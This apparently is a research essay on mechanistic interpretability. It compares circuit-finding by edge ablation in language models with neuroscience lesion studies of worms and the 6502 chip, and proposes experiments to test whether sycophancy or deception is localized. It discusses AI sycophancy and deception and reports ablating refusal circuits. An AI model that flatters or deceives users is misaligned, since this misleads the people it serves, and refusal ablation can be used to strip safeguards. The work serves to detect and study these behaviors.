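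Judging whether a reply is sycophantic is more subjective than judging whether a worm backed up, which makes it hard to write the matched prompts that edge ablation needs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that researchers can build such pairs for templated tasks, like choosing between two names, but that doing so is substantially harder for natural or multi-step behavior. Worm biologists faced a milder form of this problem when they scored where a worm ended up instead of how it moved. They made progress by measuring something narrower, and the same approach should help with sycophancy.

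### Does a model have neuromodulators?

The residual stream resembles the worm's whole signaling system more than it resembles neuromodulation by peptides, which is one kind of signaling among several. Any later component can read what an earlier one added to the stream if its weights are sensitive to that direction, much as any cell with the right receptor can respond to a peptide. But the stream carries all the signals between components, including the specific, fast ones that would cross synapses in a worm.

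The prompt is a better match in one respect, because an instruction early in a conversation can change how the same weights process everything that follows. In the experiment by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, changing only the instruction removed most of the sycophancy. Similarly, NPR-1 can switch a worm from gathering to avoidance without adding or removing a synapse. Instructions can have this effect because the current text determines which positions attention heads take information from, and because an MLP unit's response to one signal depends on the others it receives.

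An instruction in a prompt differs from a peptide modulator in how it spreads. Peptides bypass the worm's wiring, so a synaptic map does not show them. An instruction reaches the rest of the model through ordinary edges, which a researcher can cut one by one. A prompt also carries detailed content, such as which answer the user prefers, whereas a modulator mostly sets a state.

The practical lesson from neuromodulators still applies to language models. An attention head that matters only under an instruction to flatter may look useless on neutral prompts, just as the RMG neuron may look useless in a worm that is not gathering. Researchers therefore have to test ablations in the conditions that produce the behavior, and a circuit found under one instruction may not be the one the model uses under another.

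### Thirty-four billion pairs

Towlson and Barabási could look for backups by testing every pair of neurons in their wiring model. A language model has far too many edges for that. The refusal search by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu covered 260,956 edges, and those were only the edges leading up to layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The number of pairs is

260,956 × 260,955 / 2 ≈ 34.05 billion

At a thousand tests per second on a single prompt, trying every pair would take about 13 months, and every set of three about 94,000 years.

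Gradient methods avoid most of this work by scoring all the edges in a few passes through the model, but they give each edge its own score and say nothing directly about pairs. A small example shows what gets lost. Let edges a and b each carry 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, and let the behavior M depend on them in one of two ways:

either edge is enough: M = a + b − ab

both edges are needed: M = ab

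In both cases M is 1 on the original prompt and falls to 0 when both edges are cut.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of cutting both | −1 | −1 |
| EAP score for each edge | 0 | −1 |
| EAP-IG score for each edge, averaged over the whole path | −½ | −½ |
| Mixed second derivative, ∂²M/∂a∂b | −1 | +1 |

EAP takes the gradient at the original values. In the first case, the gradient with respect to a is 1 − b = 0, and the same holds for b, so EAP misses both backups. In the second case, it gives each edge full credit, so the scores add up to twice the true effect. EAP-IG does better because its scores add up to the right total in both cases. But like Shapley values, its scores are the same whether a and b are substitutes or partners. Someone who wants to disable the behavior needs to know which they are, because cutting one edge is enough if they are partners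 but has no effect if they are substitutes.

The last row does distinguish the two cases, but it describes a pair of edges, so there are again 34 billion such numbers. Differentiating a second time can give one edge's interactions with all the others at once, which reduces the work to about 261,000 calculations. Those would still describe only small changes around the original values, so a backup that starts working only when the main route is completely gone could have a mixed derivative of zero.

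Methods that learn their scores from many simultaneous cuts, such as Matryoshka attribution, account for some interactions without listing them, so they are more promising than a faster search over pairs. However, they produce a good set of edges, and someone still has to work out how those edges depend on one another.

### A chip that engineers fully understand

Even if researchers overcame these difficulties and knew the effect of removing every part, they might still misunderstand the system. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know how this chip works at every level, so researchers can check whether a method gives the right answer.

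Hobbyists had already photographed the chip through a microscope, identified its 3,510 transistors and traced the wires between them. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviors. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
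|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One or two | 385 |
| All three | 1,560 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. A biologist who saw the same result in an animal might have concluded that the neurons were specific to one behavior. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that are not specific to any game.

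Suppose that, of the three games, only *Donkey Kong* subtracts two numbers while it starts up. Removing any transistor that the chip needs for subtraction will then stop *Donkey Kong* and spare the others. The ablation result is correct, but the label wrongly implies that a fourth game will start normally without that transistor. That game will fail if it also subtracts during startup.

Other methods had similar limits. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none was directly involved in setting it. An analysis of activity across the whole chip did pick out the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. But no one could have explained from these results alone how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

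Interpretability researchers run the same risk when they label attention heads by the behavior that fails without them. According to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), many studies in the field seem to treat locating the components that affect a behavior as explaining the mechanism. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which applies the chip study to AI, likewise argues that a list of dependencies cannot replace identifying organized components and what they do.

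### How much the chip study proves

One objection is that the chip was a poor stand-in for a brain. The Economist's *Through a glass, darkly* (2017) cites machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux's view that the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be, because it handles information one step at a time and brains do many things at once. Jonas and Kording agree that one should be wary of generalizing, but argue that most of the differences ought to make the chip *easier* to analyze. It has one type of transistor, few modules and no noise, and they consider its scale and specialization closer to *C. elegans* than to a mouse. A transformer is somewhere between the chip and a brain, because its layers work in sequence but the many heads in each layer work in parallel.

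Jonas and Kording themselves give a more telling reply, which concerns the choice of behaviors. Starting a video game uses a large part of the chip. They write that removing transistors could have produced more meaningful results if they had been able to make the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. The worm's touch response is closer to a single operation, which helps explain why ablation worked there. In a language model, choosing between "Mary" and "John" is also closer to a single operation, while flattering a user over several paragraphs is more like starting a game such as *Donkey Kong*.

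The chip also has localized parts, such as an adder that sits in a known place and does one thing. The ablations didn't reveal the adder because no game corresponds to addition. Likewise, a language model could have localized parts even if a search for a deception circuit failed. It might have compact mechanisms for tracking what a listener knows or for comparing a claim with the facts, and use them in both deceptive and honest replies.

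Fakhar and Hilgetag responded to the chip study by removing parts in combination, which exposed interactions that single removals had missed in their game-playing network. Combinations are most useful when they test a specific idea about how the parts are organized, and three such experiments can be more informative than thousands of unplanned pairs. Hu and colleagues describe an example from mice. Before a planned movement, neurons on both sides of the brain show activity that predicts which way the mouse will move. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to act. So each side can hold the plan, and either can restore the other.

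Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests stimulating parts as well as removing them. An experimenter could vary the voltage on one transistor to learn what a transistor does, then do the same with the few that form a logic gate, and then a whole adder. This would probably work on the chip, but in a brain nobody knows where one module ends and the next begins. Brains also tend to change subtly when damaged, whereas a chip usually either runs or crashes. In larval zebrafish, destroying cells in an area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. Language models are more like the fish in this respect, since zeroing Pandey's 13 shared heads in Gemma made it *more* sycophantic.

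Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists should test their tools on artificial networks before trusting them on brains. Circuit researchers have begun to test their own methods in a similar way, using planted circuits and transformers compiled from known programs. A method needs to pass such tests, but passing is not very reassuring, because these systems are much smaller than the models that raise concerns about deception.

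### Comparing the graph with chance

Neuroscientists have spent two decades describing brains as networks, and *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 position paper, argues that interpretability researchers should borrow their statistical methods. The most useful is the null model, a set of random graphs that share the basic properties of the real graph. A pattern in the real graph counts as a finding only if it is stronger there than in the random graphs.

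Take the "rich club," a group of highly connected nodes that also connect to one another. The measure is

Φnorm(k) = Φ(k) / Φrand(k)

where Φ(k) is the share of possible connections present among nodes with more than k connections, and Φrand(k) is the average share in random graphs whose nodes have the same numbers of connections. If the busiest heads in a model have 60% of their possible connections, that may sound like a tightly knit core. But if the random graphs average 58%, the ratio is only 1.03, and the core is little more than a side effect of the heads being busy.

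Network analysis could let researchers identify likely backups before ablating a head, if the components that compensate for its loss belong to a rich club. It also suits cases where fine-tuning makes a model deceptive while barely changing its weights, since what changed would be the pattern of influence between components. As a first test, the paper proposes treating attention heads as nodes and the measured effects of patching as edges, then checking whether network statistics predict the results of new patching experiments better than counting components does.

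The paper reports no experiments and describes the obstacles openly. Researchers have to choose the nodes, the prompts, the threshold for an edge and the null model, and each choice can change the answer. Since a transformer connects nearly everything to everything, some of the standard statistics may be trivial. A proper random comparison is worth adopting even if rich clubs turn out not to matter.

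### Fewer variables instead of fewer edges

A behavior that uses thousands of edges might still have a simple description. Model reduction means starting from a detailed simulation and looking for the fewest quantities that predict its output in one chosen condition. Neuroscientists have done this for simulated rat cortical neurons, which receive thousands of inputs. They could predict a neuron's output with 97% accuracy from where on the cell the inputs arrived, when they arrived, and how recently the neuron had fired. The same description worked for seven simulated neurons with very different shapes.

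At best, this approach could produce a short rule for when a model will give in to a user, perhaps based on the model's confidence in its answer and how forcefully the user objects. The same rule might hold for several models even if their attention heads have nothing in common. But the rat result covers only single neurons in anesthetized animals whose whiskers were touched, and more complicated conditions may need more variables. A rule that predicts a behavior also doesn't show which part of the model to change.

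Researchers can take a middle course by still looking inside the model but using features or subspaces as the units. Li and Subramani's results show why choosing the unit is hard. They found a separate circuit for each example of a task, then measured how much of each circuit consisted of units that recurred in at least half of the examples. The results with EAP-IG were as follows.

| Unit | Typical share of an example's circuit that recurs | Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
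|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP units | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The large units are consistent and the small ones are specific, but neither kind is both. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features did not solve this problem, because they were about as specific as MLP units and only slightly more consistent.

Subspaces might be reproducible even when individual features are not. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining a few directions. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (1, 1) and (1, −1), so two researchers who each found one of these pairs would have the same plane but no feature in common. Hu and colleagues report a similar pattern in independently trained sparse autoencoders, whose individual features can be unstable while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

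The best evidence for this proposal comes from work on refusal. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu built a refusal circuit in two stages, splitting the search at the layer where they had found the refusal direction. The circuit had 10,699 edges and a faithfulness of 85.6%, compared with 71.1% for a circuit of the same size from a direct search. When the model wrote freely with only the two-stage circuit intact, it refused 90.6% of harmful requests, compared with 51.6% with only the direct circuit and 98.4% for the full model. Direct search needed 21,605 edges to produce a connected circuit that was just as faithful.

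A single direction worked much less well for sycophancy. Using several might help, but the more dimensions a subspace has, the less precisely it localizes the behavior. A subspace with as many dimensions as the residual stream is the whole stream, so it doesn't localize the behavior at all. Researchers would therefore have to report the number of dimensions as carefully as the number of edges.

### Building up from the parts

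Kording has since argued for a more ambitious approach to the worm, which he and the neuroscientist Ed Boyden set out in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (The Transmitter, 2025). They think guessing at mechanisms and testing the guesses one at a time is hopeless in a large brain, because there are so many possible hypotheses that almost all are wrong. They would rather measure the parts and their interactions, then simulate the whole brain.

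The worm's nervous system is small enough for a first attempt at simulation. Researchers would activate each neuron, or sets of neurons, while recording the rest, then map the wiring and molecules of the same animals. Existing data on wiring, molecules and activity are hard to combine because they come from different worms. Each measured relation between input and output would become one piece of the simulation. Researchers could check the simulation by removing an ion channel both in it and in a real worm, then comparing the results. A simulation that passed such checks would predict the effects of ablations nobody had performed, including combinations too numerous to try in animals.

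Researchers can already simulate a language model perfectly by running it, but this has not made its behavior easy to explain, just as a perfect simulation of the 6502 microprocessor did not explain the chip. The practice of characterizing parts before behaviors could still carry over. A researcher could measure what one MLP layer does across many prompts, write a simpler substitute, and check whether the model still works with the substitute in place. Transcoders are a step in this direction. The same test would apply to every behavior at once, so researchers would not have to define a behavior such as sycophancy first. However, this approach would take a lot of work, and a faithful account of a thousand components might be as hard to read as the model itself.

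### An experiment that could show localization

Any of these units could be used to test directly whether a behavior is localized. Edges are the natural place to begin because search methods for them already exist. The behavior should be narrow, such as agreeing with a user's false claim on a question the model otherwise answers correctly.

The researchers would find a circuit on one set of prompts, hold it fixed, and measure its faithfulness on other prompts at many sizes, most of them small. The invented figures below show what the results might look like.

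| Share of edges kept | Faithfulness if localized | Faithfulness if diffuse | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45% | 2% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 15% | 1% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 5% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 30% |

When Qwen2.5-7B is instructed to be sycophantic, its behavior has so far looked more like what the diffuse column describes, though that behavior was much broader than the one proposed here.

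The random circuits need to have the same number of edges as the real one, connect the same layers and have unbroken paths from input to output. The necessity test should include them too. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated 3,000 selected edges, the model's log-odds of refusing fell from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating three matched random sets left them between 4.5 and 4.7. A necessity score for sycophancy would be much more informative alongside scores for matched random sets at every circuit size.

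Next, the researchers would check which abilities the model keeps when they ablate the circuit. They would need more specific tests than a general language benchmark. For sycophancy, the model should still be able to agree with true claims, follow instructions and recall the facts in question. For deception, it should still make honest plans of similar difficulty. Ablating the circuits for these other tasks should also disrupt sycophancy or deception less than ablating the circuit identified for that behavior.

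The new prompts should differ in more than their topic. Some should reword the user's claim, some should express doubt without offering an answer, and some should come from real conversations. If the circuit works on the reworded claims but fails on the expressions of doubt, it explains only one form of caving. These prompts would also reveal the *Donkey Kong* mistake, because a label that is too specific or too general makes wrong predictions about new cases.

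Finally, other researchers should repeat the whole procedure on several models of different sizes and from different developers. The heads will not match, but researchers can compare the curves and what the parts do. Stating the thresholds in advance would help, for example 85% faithfulness with no more than 1% of the edges.

A poor curve would be harder to interpret than a good one, because the search may have missed a small circuit. To find out how likely that is, researchers could train a small circuit for some new behavior into a model of the same size and see whether the same search recovers it.
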